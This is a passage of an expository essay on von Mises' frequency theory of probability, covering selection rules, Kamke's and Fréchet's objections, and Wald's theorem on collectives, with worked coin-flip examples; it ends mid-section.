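# Von Mises' collectives: choosing the selection rules before judging a sequence random

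## What did von Mises mean by a collective?

A collective (German: *Kollektiv*) is an idealised, infinite sequence of chance outcomes, like the results of a coin tossed without end. Each outcome has a stable long-run frequency. Picking out some of the tosses by a rule does not change that frequency, as long as the decision to pick a toss doesn't depend on its result. The applied mathematician Richard von Mises (1883–1953) introduced the idea in 1919 as a foundation for all of probability theory. He defined the probability of an outcome as its long-run frequency in a collective.

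Von Mises did not list the selection rules he had in mind, and much of the later argument about collectives concerns that omission. No sequence with a frequency strictly between 0 and 1 keeps that frequency under every conceivable way of selecting terms, so mathematicians came to call a sequence random only relative to a stated family of rules. The timing of that choice matters, because someone who picks the rules after seeing the sequence can make almost any sequence count as random.

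Most mathematicians today start from different axioms, which Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933. Kolmogorov took probability as a basic term, a number that attaches to events and obeys a few rules, and left its meaning open. Von Mises' axioms describe collectives and, as the logician Michiel van Lambalgen points out in *Roots of Randomness*, do not contain the word "probability", which is defined afterwards. The two men disagreed less than their followers did. Kolmogorov wrote in 1933 that he had largely followed von Mises in explaining how the theory applies to real events. The statistician Yap quotes this remark in *Why Read "Probability, Statistics and Truth" by Richard von Mises Now* to argue against the habit of treating von Mises as the loser of a contest.

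### Frequencies and their limits

The computer scientist Vitányi, in *Randomness*, prints the results of flipping a quarter 26 times, with 1 for one side of the coin and 0 for the other:

1 0 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 0

The relative frequency of ones in a stretch of this record is the number of ones divided by the number of terms. After five flips it is 2/5, or 0.4. After ten it is 0.5, after twenty 0.55, and after all 26 it is 12/26, about 0.46. If the flipping continued, most people would expect this frequency to vary less and less and settle near one half.

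The limiting frequency is the value that the relative frequency approaches as an infinite sequence continues. Precisely, $p$ is the limiting frequency of ones if, for every margin $\varepsilon > 0$, however small, there is a place $N$ after which the relative frequency always stays within $\varepsilon$ of $p$. Some sequences have no limiting frequency. For example, if a sequence consists of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, with each block twice as long as the last, the relative frequency of ones keeps swinging between roughly 1/3 and 2/3.

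A result can have a limiting frequency of 0 and still occur infinitely often. For example, a sequence with ones only at places 1, 10, 100, 1000 and so on contains infinitely many ones, but their limiting frequency is 0. Von Mises accepted that an event of probability 0 can therefore happen, even infinitely often. The mathematician Per Martin-Löf, whose definition of randomness dates from the 1960s, thought that von Mises had strained his usually good intuition on this point to protect his own definition.

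Could a random sequence simply be one that has a limiting frequency? Consider

0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 …

In the sequence 0 1 0 1 …, the limiting frequency of ones is 1/2, the value for a fair coin, but nobody would believe that a coin produced it. The terms in the even places are all ones, with limiting frequency 1, and the terms in the odd places are all zeros. A gambler who bet only on the even places would win every time, as Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen note of a similar sequence in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness* (2009). Two ones in a row also never occur, though with a fair coin they should occur a quarter of the time, so a limiting frequency alone does not determine how often successive ones occur. In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, a 1940 address to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, von Mises insisted that any theory of probability needs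 some axiom from which the value $p^2$ for two successive ones follows, where $p$ is the probability of a single one.

In his popular lectures, von Mises used the example of a road with a large stone at every mile and a small one at every tenth of a mile in between. The large stones have a limiting frequency of 1/10, but a walker who has just passed one knows exactly where the next one is.

### First the collective, then the probability

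Von Mises held that probability theory describes mass phenomena and repetitive events, just as geometry describes space and mechanics describes motion. His examples included games of chance, deaths in a large population, and the jostling of particles in a fluid. He promoted this view for the rest of his career, including in a 1928 book for general readers (in English, *Probability, Statistics and Truth*) and a 1931 textbook. He fled Berlin for Turkey in 1933, moved to the United States in 1939, and continued to promote the view as a professor at Harvard.

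Von Mises knew that people use the word "probability" more widely. In the 1940 address he refused to apply his theory to the question of how probable it is that Napoleon was a historical person rather than a solar myth, because it concerns one isolated fact that belongs to no sequence of uniform observations. He added that physicists had likewise given "energy" a precise meaning without trying to change how people use the word in everyday speech.

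He condensed the view into a maxim, *Erst das Kollektiv, dann die Wahrscheinlichkeit* (first the collective, then the probability). Its most awkward consequence is that a single event has no probability of its own. His standard example is "Mr. X", a man of forty who belongs to the group of men who took out insurance before reaching forty, after a full medical examination and at the normal premium. Of that group, a fraction of 0.011 died in their forty-first year. Von Mises called it "utter nonsense" to say that Mr. X himself has a probability of 0.011 of dying in the coming year, because the figure describes the group. Mr. X also belongs to larger groups, such as one that includes similar women, and to smaller ones, such as the married men among the insured, and each group may have a different death rate. In the 1940 version of the example, the group becomes a sequence covering a large number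 of healthy forty-year-old men, with a 1 for each who lives past his forty-first birthday and a 0 for each who dies before it. The probability is the limiting frequency in that sequence.

Von Mises argued that narrowing the group by adding more facts about Mr. X would not produce a probability that fits him personally. The process has no natural end, he said, and anyone who carries it through will be "left finally with this individual alone", for whom there is no meaningful frequency.

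The philosopher C. D. Broad objected to this argument when he reviewed the second German edition for the journal *Mind*. Broad (1937), in *Critical Notices*, observed that if "probability" means a limiting frequency in an infinite class, then by definition a single death cannot have one, and there is no need to consider the various classes that contain Mr. X (Mr. Smith in the review). Against someone who does give single events a probability, the argument proves only that the probability must always be stated relative to some data, which such a person already knew. Broad seems right about the logic, but the example still illustrates clearly that a probability statement is incomplete until the speaker has said what it is relative to. Both sides accept this, and on von Mises' theory the statement must be relative to a collective.

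Broad's second worry was about the forty-year-olds. We can imagine throwing a die forever, but only a limited number of Englishmen reach forty in 1937, and each can die only once. Broad doubted that anyone could legitimately extend them into an infinite class.

### Infinite sequences and straight lines

Nobody has observed an infinite sequence, so the complaint applies to more than death statistics. Von Mises answered that geometry works with infinite lines, although every straight line we meet in reality is finite. The notion of parallels, for example, makes no sense for short segments. An infinite collective idealises a long finite record in the same way. Van Lambalgen reads the infinity as a technical convenience that von Mises would gladly have dropped if there had been an equally good finite version of the theory.

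The drawback is that, as Vitányi stresses, no finite record can show that a limit exists. A frequency that has looked steady over a million throws could start to swing in the next million and never settle. The existence of the limit is an assumption, and von Mises presented it as one, based on long experience with dice, lotteries and insurance.

Von Mises assumed that frequencies are stable rather than deriving this from the strong law of large numbers. That law, a theorem of ordinary probability theory, shows that among all sequences of independent tosses of a coin with probability $p$ of heads, those whose frequency of heads tends to $p$ have total probability 1. Von Mises pointed out that to get from "this has probability 1" to "this is what happens", one must already read that particular probability as a statement about frequencies, so he preferred to read all probabilities that way from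 the start. His opponents replied that their approach explains the stability of frequencies, while he merely assumes it. Karl Popper, for example, took probability to be a physical tendency of the coin and its surroundings, and then added the premise that events of probability 0 may be neglected. Van Lambalgen thinks that premise badly needs justification, so the choice is between assuming that frequencies are stable and assuming something else that implies it.

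Vervoort (2026), in *A unified interpretation of probability*, defends von Mises on this point by comparing a frequency with any other measured quantity. If a magnetometer reads 0.5 tesla for a long time and then jumps to 0.7, a physicist looks for whatever changed in the apparatus or the surroundings, rather than concluding that magnetic fields have no definite strength. The physicist would treat a frequency that did not settle in the same way. Vervoort also argues that one can drop the infinite limit and define a probability up to a stated precision, which more trials can always improve. This removes the infinity from the first half of the definition, but the trouble over families of rules arises in the second half, about picking out subsequences, with or without infinity.

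### The two conditions

For sequences of zeros and ones the definition fits in two lines. Write the sequence as $x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots$, where every term is 0 or 1. It is a collective if

1. the limiting frequency of ones exists: $\displaystyle\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{x_1+x_2+\dots+x_n}{n}=p$ for some number $p$;
2. for every admissible selection rule that picks out infinitely many places $n_1<n_2<n_3<\dots$, the selected terms have the same limiting frequency: $\displaystyle\lim_{k\to\infty}\frac{x_{n_1}+x_{n_2}+\dots+x_{n_k}}{k}=p$.

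Von Mises called the second condition the axiom of randomness. A sequence that meets it for a given rule is invariant under that rule. The rule must select infinitely many places because a finite selection has no limiting frequency to compare.

Everything now hangs on "admissible". In 1919 von Mises put the restriction in words: one must choose the places without making use of the differences between the outcomes. By 1940 he had a formula. A selection rule, or in his term a place selection, is a list of functions

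$$s_1,\quad s_2(x_1),\quad s_3(x_1,x_2),\quad \ldots,\quad s_n(x_1,\ldots,x_{n-1}),\quad \ldots$$

each of which has the value 0 or 1. If $s_n=1$, the $n$th term goes into the subsequence; if $s_n=0$, it stays out. The arguments of $s_n$ stop at $x_{n-1}$. To see how this works, imagine somebody who uncovers the sequence one term at a time and must say "take" or "skip" before each term appears. That person may consult everything already on the table, and nothing else about the sequence.

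Van Lambalgen gives three examples.

The *prime places* rule selects the $n$th term if $n$ is prime, so $s_n$ depends only on $n$, not on the outcomes.

One selection rule takes the $n$th term if the nine terms before it were all ones. A gambler who believes in the "maturity of chances", the idea that a tail must be due after so many heads, would use this rule.

*A second coin.* Toss another coin alongside the first, and take the $n$th term if the other coin shows heads on its $n$th toss.

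The second-coin rule differs from the others because the value of $s_n$ comes from outside the sequence. This is harmless if the coins are unrelated. But if a hidden magnet makes the second coin always fall the same way as the first, then "take the places where the second coin shows heads" picks out exactly the heads of the first coin, and the frequency of heads jumps to 1. The wording of the rule is the same in both cases. Van Lambalgen concludes that admissibility generally depends on the sequence and the process behind it as well as on the rule, and that for a rule like this one somebody has to examine the coins to find out whether it is admissible. For rules defined by a plain prescription, such as taking the prime places, one can judge from the prescription.

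The 1940 address contains a further rule, and Vitányi's 26 flips will do to try it on. Take the first term. After that, if $n$ is prime, take the $n$th term when the term before it was 0; if $n$ is not prime, take it when the term before it was 1. So:

- Place 2 is prime and the term before it is 1: skip.
- Place 3 is prime and the term before it is 0: take it. It is a 0.
- Place 4 is not prime and the term before it is 0: skip.
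- Places 5 and 6 also fail, and place 7, a prime after a 0, goes in. It is a 1.

The rule selects twelve places when applied through to the end of the sequence. The table compares this result with those of two simpler rules. It uses a run of two ones instead of nine because nine in a row do not occur.

| Rule | Places it picks out | Terms there | Frequency of ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every place | 1 to 26 | the whole record | 12/26 ≈ 0.46 |
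| Prime places | 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 | 0 0 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 | 4/9 ≈ 0.44 |
| After two ones in a row | 9, 12, 17, 18, 21 | 0 0 1 0 0 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| Von Mises' rule of 1940 | 1, 3, 7, 8, 9, 12, 13, 16, 18, 19, 20, 21 | 1 0 1 1 0 0 0 1 0 1 1 0 | 6/12 = 0.50 |

Two of the rules barely change the frequency. The places after two ones show a frequency of 0.20, but there are only five of them, and five tosses of a fair coin give at most one head nearly one time in five. The second condition concerns the limit, so a record of 26 flips can neither confirm nor refute it.

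### The excluded gambling system

Von Mises meant the examples to be read as betting systems. A gambler who follows a selection rule bets on the terms it picks out and skips the others. Suppose the gambler always bets on a one at a fair price, paying $p$ and receiving 1 if a one comes up. After $k$ bets the net gain is the number of ones among them minus $kp$, so the average gain per bet is $f_k - p$, where $f_k$ is the frequency of ones so far among the chosen terms. In a collective $f_k$ tends to $p$ for every admissible rule, so the average gain tends to 0. In the sequence 0 1 0 1 …, by contrast, $p = 1/2$ and a gambler who bets only on the even places gains 1/2 on every bet.

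Von Mises therefore also called the axiom of randomness the principle of the excluded gambling system. He based it on experience: people have tried betting systems for as long as there have been casinos, and casinos have stayed in business. Broad also cites governments that run lotteries, and Vitányi cites insurance companies.

Von Mises compared the principle with the conservation of energy. After inventors kept failing to build a machine that runs forever without fuel, physicists adopted that law as a principle instead of proving it from something more basic. Von Mises likewise turned a long history of failed gambling systems into an axiom about sequences. Van Lambalgen suggests that a closer match would be the second law of thermodynamics, which says that disorder in an isolated system does not decrease. Critics can imagine selections that would beat a collective, much as the physicist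 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a demon sorting molecules to lower disorder, but neither happens in reality.

The comparison with perpetual motion holds up as an account of how von Mises arrived at his axiom, but it is weaker as a defence of the axiom's exact wording. One working perpetual-motion machine would refute the conservation of energy, while a gambler's winning streak, however long, is compatible with any limiting frequency. Broad called it highly questionable whether gamblers' experience shows that limiting frequencies exist and stay the same under selection. Casinos have established only the rougher claim that nobody has found a way of choosing when to bet that pays over the long runs people actually play. The principle also covers only gamblers who stake a fixed amount and choose when to play. The French mathematician Jean Ville showed in the 1930s that it does not extend to gamblers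 who vary their stakes.

### Two senses of "in advance"

People who explain collectives tend to say that the selection must be made "in advance", and the phrase can mean two quite different things.

A selection rule is admissible if it decides whether to select each term before that term appears, without using that term or any later one. The formula $s_n(x_1,\ldots,x_{n-1})$ expresses this requirement for a single rule.

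A whole family of rules can also be fixed in advance, which means that somebody settled it before the outcomes to which it will be applied, and without using them. The formula for $s_n$ does not guarantee this, since it does not show how anybody picked that rule out of all the possible ones.

A selection rule can be admissible even if it was chosen after seeing the data. Suppose a gambler studies the 26 flips of the quarter, notices that four of the five flips after a double one were zeros, and proposes betting on zero after every double one. The rule is admissible because at each flip it depends only on the two flips before. But the gambler chose it by looking at the entire record, so its success on that record is no evidence about the coin.

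Someone can also choose the family so that 0 1 0 1 0 1 … passes for random. If the family contains only the admissible rule "take every third place", the selected terms are 0 1 0 1 …. The frequency is still 1/2, so the sequence is random relative to that family. It fails if the family also contains the rule "take the even places", which selects only 1s. It also fails for the prime places, which yield a single 1 followed by only zeros, because 2 is the only even prime. Whether the verdict is worth anything depends on how the rules in the family were chosen.

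In an extreme case, somebody reads the whole sequence, lists the places where the ones stand, and offers that list as a selection rule. Each $s_n$ is then a constant, so the list satisfies the formula, which led critics to claim that no collective exists. Von Mises dismissed such a list because it blatantly uses the outcomes. His verbal definition of 1919 rules it out, but the formula of 1940 does so only if one adds that the rules existed before the outcomes.

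By 1940 von Mises was working with that addition. To show that his theory could not lead to contradictions, he relied on a result of the mathematicians Abraham Wald and Arthur Copeland. Their theorem applies to any countable set of selection rules, meaning a set whose members can be listed as first, second, third and so on. The set must be given first, and the theorem then supplies sequences that keep their frequency under every rule in it.

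## Can a sequence survive every possible selection rule?

Wald proved his theorem to answer von Mises' critics, who had argued for years that collectives do not exist. The standard version of their argument came from the German mathematician Erich Kamke. Kamke (1933) makes it in only four steps in *Über neuere Begründungen der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, a report on recent foundations of probability for the German mathematical society.

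1. Suppose that $x$ is a collective of zeros and ones, and that its limiting frequency of ones, $p$, lies strictly between 0 and 1. Then both ones and zeros occur infinitely often in $x$.
2. Consider all infinite increasing sequences of whole numbers, such as 2, 3, 5, 7, … or 1, 10, 100, 1000, …. Anyone can form this collection without knowing anything about $x$.
3. Somewhere in the collection is the sequence $n_1<n_2<n_3<\dots$ of exactly those places where $x$ has a one.
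4. Use that sequence as a selection rule: take the $n$th term if $n$ is on the list, and otherwise skip it. The selected terms are 1 1 1 1 …, with limiting frequency 1. Since $p$ is less than 1, the frequency has changed, so $x$ was not a collective after all.

Nothing in the argument depends on which $x$ we started with, so it appears to dispose of all of them.

A short example shows where the list comes from. The first four flips of Vitányi's quarter were 1 0 0 1. There are sixteen ways to choose places from four, if we count choosing none. One of the sixteen, places 1 and 4, picks out only ones, and another, places 2 and 3, picks out only zeros. If the flips had come out 0 1 1 0 instead, places 2 and 3 would have picked out the ones. Whatever the coin does, one of the sixteen lists fits it perfectly. The full record of 26 flips has $2^{26}$ lists, about 67 million, and among them is

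1, 4, 7, 8, 10, 11, 15, 16, 17, 19, 20, 22,

which selects twelve terms, all of them ones. For an infinite sequence nobody could write the whole list down, but the reasoning is the same.

Requiring a rule to react to the earlier outcomes, instead of being a bare list of places, doesn't help. Bienvenu and colleagues point out that many functions of the preceding terms also pick out only the 1s in a given sequence. Such a function has to answer "take" or "skip" for every possible string of earlier outcomes, but when we apply it to the quarter, the only strings that come up are the quarter's own beginnings. So it can answer "take" at the outset, "skip" after 1, "skip" after 1 0, "take" after 1 0 0, and so on, and anything at all for the other strings. Every such function satisfies von Mises' formula for a selection rule.

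### The argument at Geneva

At a conference in Geneva in October 1937, the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet gave a survey lecture on the foundations of probability, with a long list of objections to von Mises. He restated Kamke's argument as a dilemma, in a passage that van Lambalgen quotes in *Roots of Randomness*. If the totality of imaginable selections has no precise meaning, then neither does the axiom of randomness. If the totality is well defined, it includes the selection that keeps only the trials in which the event has happened or will happen, and the selection that keeps only the remaining trials. At least one of these selections is infinite, and the frequency of the event in it is either 1 or 0. Hence no collective gives an event a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

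Fréchet thought this obvious and found it hard to understand how von Mises could still write that nobody had produced a concrete example of a contradiction.

Fréchet's two selections show that a sequence keeps the same limiting frequency under every selection rule only if it is eventually constant. If a sequence has infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, one selection gives the frequency 1 and the other gives 0, so no single number $p$ can be the limit for both. If a sequence has only ones or only zeros from some place onwards, so does every infinite selection from it, and the limiting frequency stays the same. Even the sequence with ones only at places 1, 10, 100, 1000 and so on fails, because its limiting frequency is 0 but selecting just those places gives 1. A theory of probability that applied only to eventually constant sequences would be useless, because they are poor models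 of chance.

### Why von Mises was unmoved

Most people's first reaction to Kamke's argument is that it cheats. Von Mises made roughly the same objection, replying that Kamke's list uses only the outcomes, which the 1919 definition forbids. Broad stated the requirement more clearly, saying that whether a member of the sequence is selected must be independent of its outcome. But Kamke's list for the quarter includes the number 7 because the seventh flip was a one.

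Fréchet's version includes the words "or will happen", so a gambler who wanted to play that selection at roulette tonight would need tonight's results. Kamke proved that for every sequence there is some list that beats it, but a gambler needs a single list, chosen before the wheel turns, that beats whatever sequence then appears. In the example of four flips, someone who chooses places 1 and 4 beforehand will get two ones in only four of the sixteen possible records. That is a chance of one in four, the same as for guessing any two flips of a fair coin correctly. The principle of the excluded gambling system denies that anyone has such a list, and Kamke's argument does not refute it.

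Von Mises did not go to Geneva, but the organisers published his answers to the objections in the proceedings. According to Khrennikov's *Introduction to foundations of probability and randomness (for students in physics)* (2014), von Mises told mathematicians who wanted a proof that collectives exist to go to a casino, where they would find plenty. This is a fair answer for a physicist, but it does not answer Kamke's question, which was whether the definition contradicts itself. Casino records cannot settle that because they are all finite.

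### A theorem with the same proof

The central step of Kamke's argument was already in the paper that launched the theory, von Mises's *Grundlagen der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (1919). Von Mises proved there that no formula can give the $n$th term of a collective for every $n$. Suppose there were such a formula for a collective in which ones have a probability strictly between 0 and 1. A gambler could use it to work out, before each term appeared, whether it would be a one, and could select only the ones. This selection would be admissible, because it relies on the formula, not on the outcomes. But it would change the frequency of ones to 1, which cannot happen in a collective.

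Here is a sequence to which the theorem applies. Write down every string of zeros and ones, the shortest first, and run them together:

0 1 00 01 10 11 000 001 010 011 …

The mathematician Champernowne showed that in a sequence of this kind the limiting frequency of ones is 1/2, and that each pair, triple and longer block appears as often as expected with a fair coin. So waiting for two ones in a row before betting gives no advantage. But anyone who knows the recipe can calculate that the ones are at places 2, 6, 7, 9, 10, 16, 18, 21, 22 and so on, and bet only at those places. For von Mises, the sequence was not a collective despite its well-behaved frequencies, because a predictable sequence is not random.

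Both proofs use the list of places where the ones stand, and selecting by that list gives the ones a frequency of 1. Von Mises accepted the list as an admissible rule if somebody has a formula for the sequence, and concluded that sequences with formulas are not collectives. Kamke accepted it for every sequence and concluded that there are no collectives.

Mathematicians often prove that a strange object exists by constructing one, as they did with continuous curves that have no tangent at any point. Von Mises concluded from his theorem that, since nobody can write down a collective, we must be content with its "abstract logical existence", by which he meant only that one can reason with the concept without running into a contradiction. Because he had made existence depend on consistency, he could hardly ignore Kamke's purported contradiction, and in 1919 he had no proof that the concept was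 consistent.

### Where the two sides missed each other

Van Lambalgen finds Kamke's argument easy to dismiss, but thinks it is harder to explain why capable mathematicians found it convincing. He argues that the two sides had different ideas about what mathematical objects are, which neither side spelled out.

Kamke argued as a set theorist, for whom all infinite sequences of zeros and ones already exist in full, as do all sets of whole numbers. The set of places where $x$ has a one can therefore serve as a selection rule, just as the set of primes can.

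Von Mises thought of a function as something that somebody has constructed, and of a collective as a new kind of object. He compared collectives with the "free choice sequences" of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. A free choice sequence grows term by term and is never finished. The results of throwing a die repeatedly are an extreme example. Because only a finite beginning of the sequence exists at any moment, nobody can have the complete list of places where the ones stand.

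This explains the quarrel, but I would not call it a full defence, and neither does Zaffora Blando (2015), in *From von Mises' Impossibility of a Gambling System to Probabilistic Martingales*. She points out that an appeal to give up classical mathematics is hardly a watertight counter-argument, and that von Mises still had to prove that sequences satisfying his axioms exist. Khrennikov is more sympathetic. He observes that Kamke uses "there exists" in the classical sense, which requires no example, and that it seems impossible to give a procedure that selects only the 1s without using the value of each term. Still, most mathematicians routinely accept classical existence statements, and few would have adopted a foundation for probability that required them to stop.

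Another strand of van Lambalgen's analysis does not require anyone to change their view of infinity. A set is determined by its members, so 1, 4, 7, 8, 10, … is the same set whether somebody copied it from the record of the flips or wrote it down a year before the coin was minted. But selecting by it is cheating in the first case and innocent in the second. As with the second coin, then, admissibility is a relation between the rule and the sequence, not a property of the set. Logicians call a feature "intensional" if it depends on more than the members of a set, and van Lambalgen objects that Kamke and Fréchet both overlooked that admissibility is intensional.

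Likewise, in quantum mechanics, whether a measurement disturbs a system generally depends on both the system and the measurement. Measurements that destroy the system are an exception, since they disturb it in every case. The rule that selects the prime places is a similar exception among selection rules.

We can make the relation concrete by asking whether the rule would have been the same if an outcome had been different. If the seventh flip had been a zero, the primes would still have included 7, but Kamke's list would not have. The list behaves like the magnetised second coin. This question is hard even to pose within set theory, where $x$ is one fixed object and there is no "if it had been different".

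Suppose somebody writes down a list of tosses a year in advance, with no access to the coin, and by luck it picks out exactly the tosses that land 1. The rule clearly makes no use of the outcomes, yet it changes the frequency. Van Lambalgen's answer is that the axiom of randomness describes what does happen, not what could happen, and that it is at most a fact of experience that such rules leave frequencies alone. I find this acceptable as physics, because the luck would have to continue forever, and nobody expects to meet such a case. But if we accept it, we concede something to Kamke, because selecting "without using the outcomes" does not logically guarantee that the frequency stays the same.

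### Sound in practice, hard to state

Erhard Tornier, a mathematician then working on a rival frequency theory, did not believe that anyone could put von Mises' theory into purely mathematical form, or that trying to would help it. He wrote that the idea of selecting without regard to the outcomes makes complete sense in practice but in principle cannot be defined in purely mathematical terms, even axiomatically. He thought this might be fundamentally important and hoped that more mathematicians would take an interest in it. Van Lambalgen quotes Tornier's view as typical of the early reception.

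In a 1933 memoir, Tornier replaced the single random sequence with an infinite table. Each column represents one way the whole series of trials might turn out, and the probability of an event is the density of the columns in which it occurs.

The verdict's "in principle" seems too strong, because people can prove things about admissibility from the informal idea alone. Von Mises proved that an admissible selection from a collective is again a collective with the same frequencies. Suppose we take the terms that follow a one, and then every third term of those. The two steps amount to a single rule on the original sequence, which still selects or skips each term based only on earlier ones. So the combined selection must also have the frequency $p$. According to van Lambalgen, a mathematician named Dörge took facts like this as axioms and added the postulate that selections given by a mathematical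 law are admissible. This defines admissibility implicitly, much as axioms of geometry define points and lines. Since we can prove such things about the notion, it isn't empty, and it isn't obviously inconsistent either.

Tornier seems right that the phrase alone cannot serve as a definition. A relation between a rule and the physical source of a sequence has no counterpart in a theory whose only objects are sequences and sets. If we translate "admissible" into that theory in the most direct way, as von Mises did in 1940 with his functions $s_n(x_1,\ldots,x_{n-1})$, and then demand invariance under every such function, Kamke's conclusion follows and only sequences that are eventually constant remain. This holds for anyone who reasons classically, whether or not Kamke understood what von Mises intended.

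The first half of Fréchet's dilemma therefore deserves more credit than van Lambalgen gives it. Fréchet was wrong to think that von Mises had to accept the totality of all selections as well defined. But a critic can reasonably ask what replaces that totality, and "all the selections that do not use the outcomes" is vague until someone explains how to identify them. Zaffora Blando likewise objects that the idea is intuitive at the betting table but has no obvious translation into a precise mathematical definition.

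Von Mises eventually removed admissibility from the mathematical theory, though he didn't describe this as a concession. In his later presentations, it is only an intuitive explanation of why frequencies stay the same under selection, and the theory itself assumes that a given collective is invariant under certain selections. Whether this is true of a particular coin is a matter for observation. The change removes Kamke's contradiction, since the theory no longer has to assume invariance under the list of places where the ones occur. Wald's theorem guarantees that collectives exist for any countable family of rules. However, calling a sequence a collective now requires specifying the selections.

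## What changes when the family of rules is fixed first?

Kamke needed to have the sequence before he could list the places whose selection changes its limiting frequency. Wald instead fixed the selection rules first and then asked whether any sequence keeps its limiting frequency under all of them. If the family of rules is countable, a great many such sequences exist.

Wald took up the question at Karl Menger's mathematical seminar in Vienna. Bienvenu and colleagues recount that Popper spoke there about collectives on 6 February 1935 and that Wald immediately responded with his own proposal. Popper, like Copeland and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach before him, had chosen one particular family, the rules that wait for a given string such as 1 1 0 and take the term after it. Wald proved a result that holds for every countable family.

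### Wald's theorem

For any countable family of selection rules and any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, there are as many sequences with limiting frequency $p$ that are random relative to the family as there are real numbers.

Wald announced this without proof in a note to the Paris Academy of Sciences in January 1936. The proofs appeared in 1937, in the last volume of the seminar's proceedings. They also cover dice and other cases with finitely many outcomes, but zeros and ones are enough to show how the theorem works.

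Menger had spent two years working with Brouwer, and people in his seminar did not take it for granted that every function in the set theorist's sense counts as a rule. Wald suggested admitting only the rules that someone can construct in a given system of arithmetic. There are at most countably many of these rules, because such a system has at most countably many formulas. With a finite alphabet, we can list the formulas by length and then alphabetically. In 1940 the logician Alonzo Church proposed one family of this kind, the rules that a computer could carry out.

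The restriction is milder than it sounds, because one countable family can contain every selection rule that anyone has written or will ever write in the system.

### Almost every sequence passes

The shortest proof uses Kolmogorov's theory of probability. The American mathematician Joseph Doob proved its main step in 1936, and *Roots of Randomness* credits the result to Doob and William Feller, another critic of von Mises.

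Suppose a coin that shows 1 with probability $p$ is tossed forever, with independent tosses. Every finite beginning has a probability. For example, 1 1 0 has probability $p^2(1-p)$. A set of infinite sequences has *measure zero* if, for every $\delta>0$, we can list finite beginnings so that every sequence in the set starts with one of them and their probabilities add up to less than $\delta$. The set containing only the sequence 0 1 0 1 … has measure zero, because the probability of the sequence's first $k$ terms shrinks towards 0 as $k$ grows.

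1. *Selected tosses behave like ordinary tosses.* When a rule says "take", some beginning is already on the table and the next toss has not happened yet. That toss shows 1 with probability $p$, whatever the beginning was. The same is true of every later toss that the rule takes. So the probability that the rule selects at least $k$ terms, and that the first $k$ form a given string with $r$ ones, is at most
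$$p^{\,r}(1-p)^{k-r}.$$
This is the probability of getting that string from $k$ tosses in a row. The two are equal if the rule is certain to go on selecting. A rule that may stop can fall short.

2. *Each rule fails only on a set of measure zero.* By the strong law of large numbers, the sequences that do not have limiting frequency $p$ form a set of measure zero. Selection cannot make any set of outcomes more probable than it was for ordinary tosses. So the sequences from which a given rule selects an infinite subsequence without limiting frequency $p$ also form a set of measure zero.

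3. *Countably many such sets still have measure zero together.* Cover the failures of rule 1 with beginnings whose probabilities add up to less than $\delta/2$, those of rule 2 with less than $\delta/4$, those of rule 3 with less than $\delta/8$, and so on. The total is less than $\delta$, however long the list of rules. Put "take every term" on the list as well, so that the whole sequence must have frequency $p$ too.

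4. *What remains is large.* The sequences that pass every rule have total probability 1, so there are some. A countable set of sequences has measure zero, by the same halving trick, so there must be uncountably many. For a set defined by limits, as this one is, that means as many as there are real numbers.

The argument needs $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. If $p=0$, all the probability is on the sequence 0 0 0 0 …, so the argument gives only that sequence, although it does pass every rule. As van Lambalgen states it, Wald's theorem also holds at $p=0$ and $p=1$, but the proof takes more work. For $p=0$, one way is to toss coins whose probabilities of showing a one shrink toward 0 but have an infinite sum.

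The proof also sets no condition on a rule when it selects only finitely many terms. This exception is necessary because some families contain rules that can't all select infinitely many terms from the same sequence. For example, one rule might select every term after the first if the first is a one, and nothing otherwise, while another selects those terms only if the first is a zero. In any sequence, one of these two rules selects nothing.

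Feller thought the proof explained a good deal. He wrote in his textbook that the law of large numbers and the theorem on gambling systems together describe the properties of randomness that von Mises had stressed. Von Mises could not accept this reading, because for him the measure in the proof was not yet a probability. He could use the proof only to show that suitable sequences exist, so the claim that real coins produce them still rests on experience.

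### Building a sequence to order

Wald's proof is more informative than the measure argument, which gives no example. He showed how to construct the sequence term by term, and Bienvenu and colleagues explain the construction for a finite family of rules and $p=1/2$.

Before writing each term, we check which rules in the family would select it. This sorts the places into groups, one for each possible combination of rules. Within each group, we write 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on in turn.

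Try it with two rules, "take the prime places" and "take the term after a one". Place 1 is not prime and has nothing before it, so neither rule takes it, and as the first member of its group it gets a 1. Place 2 is prime and follows a one, so both rules take it, and it also gets a 1. Both rules take place 3 as well, so this time we write 0. Neither rule takes place 4, so it joins place 1 and gets a 0. The first twenty terms are

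1 1 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 1 1 1 0

and the groups look like this:

| Rules that take the place | Places up to 20 | Terms there |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1, 4, 9, 12, 14, 16 | 1 0 1 0 1 0 |
| prime places only | 5, 13, 17 | 1 0 1 |
| after a one only | 6, 8, 10, 15, 18, 20 | 1 0 1 0 1 0 |
| both | 2, 3, 7, 11, 19 | 1 0 1 0 1 |

In each group, the ones are never more than one ahead of the zeros. The prime-places rule selects the terms in two of the groups, so its ones are never more than two ahead, and a lead of two matters less as the selection grows. So far this rule has selected eight terms, five of them ones, and the rule for terms after a one has selected eleven, six of them ones, but the frequency of ones must tend to 1/2 under both rules.

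The same reasoning works for a family of $n$ rules, which has $2^n$ groups. For a countable family, Wald introduced the rules one at a time, far enough apart that the leftovers from the groups cannot affect any limit. If the list of rules is given and each rule takes finitely many steps to carry out, the recipe also produces each term in finitely many steps.

The recipe is consistent with von Mises' theorem of 1919 that no formula can give the terms of a collective. The theorem is about sequences that must pass any rule a gambler could work out, while Wald's sequences only have to pass the rules on the list. Anyone who knows the recipe for the twenty terms above can predict them all. For example, the rule "take a place if its group has an even number of earlier members" is admissible because it uses only earlier terms, and it selects only ones. But it is not one of the two rules we started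 with. If we add it and run the recipe again, we get a different sequence that passes all three rules but has a new spoiling rule of its own.

### "For every family" and "for every rule"

The following two statements use nearly the same words.

- For every countable family of rules, there is a sequence that passes all the rules in the family.
- There is a sequence that passes every rule.

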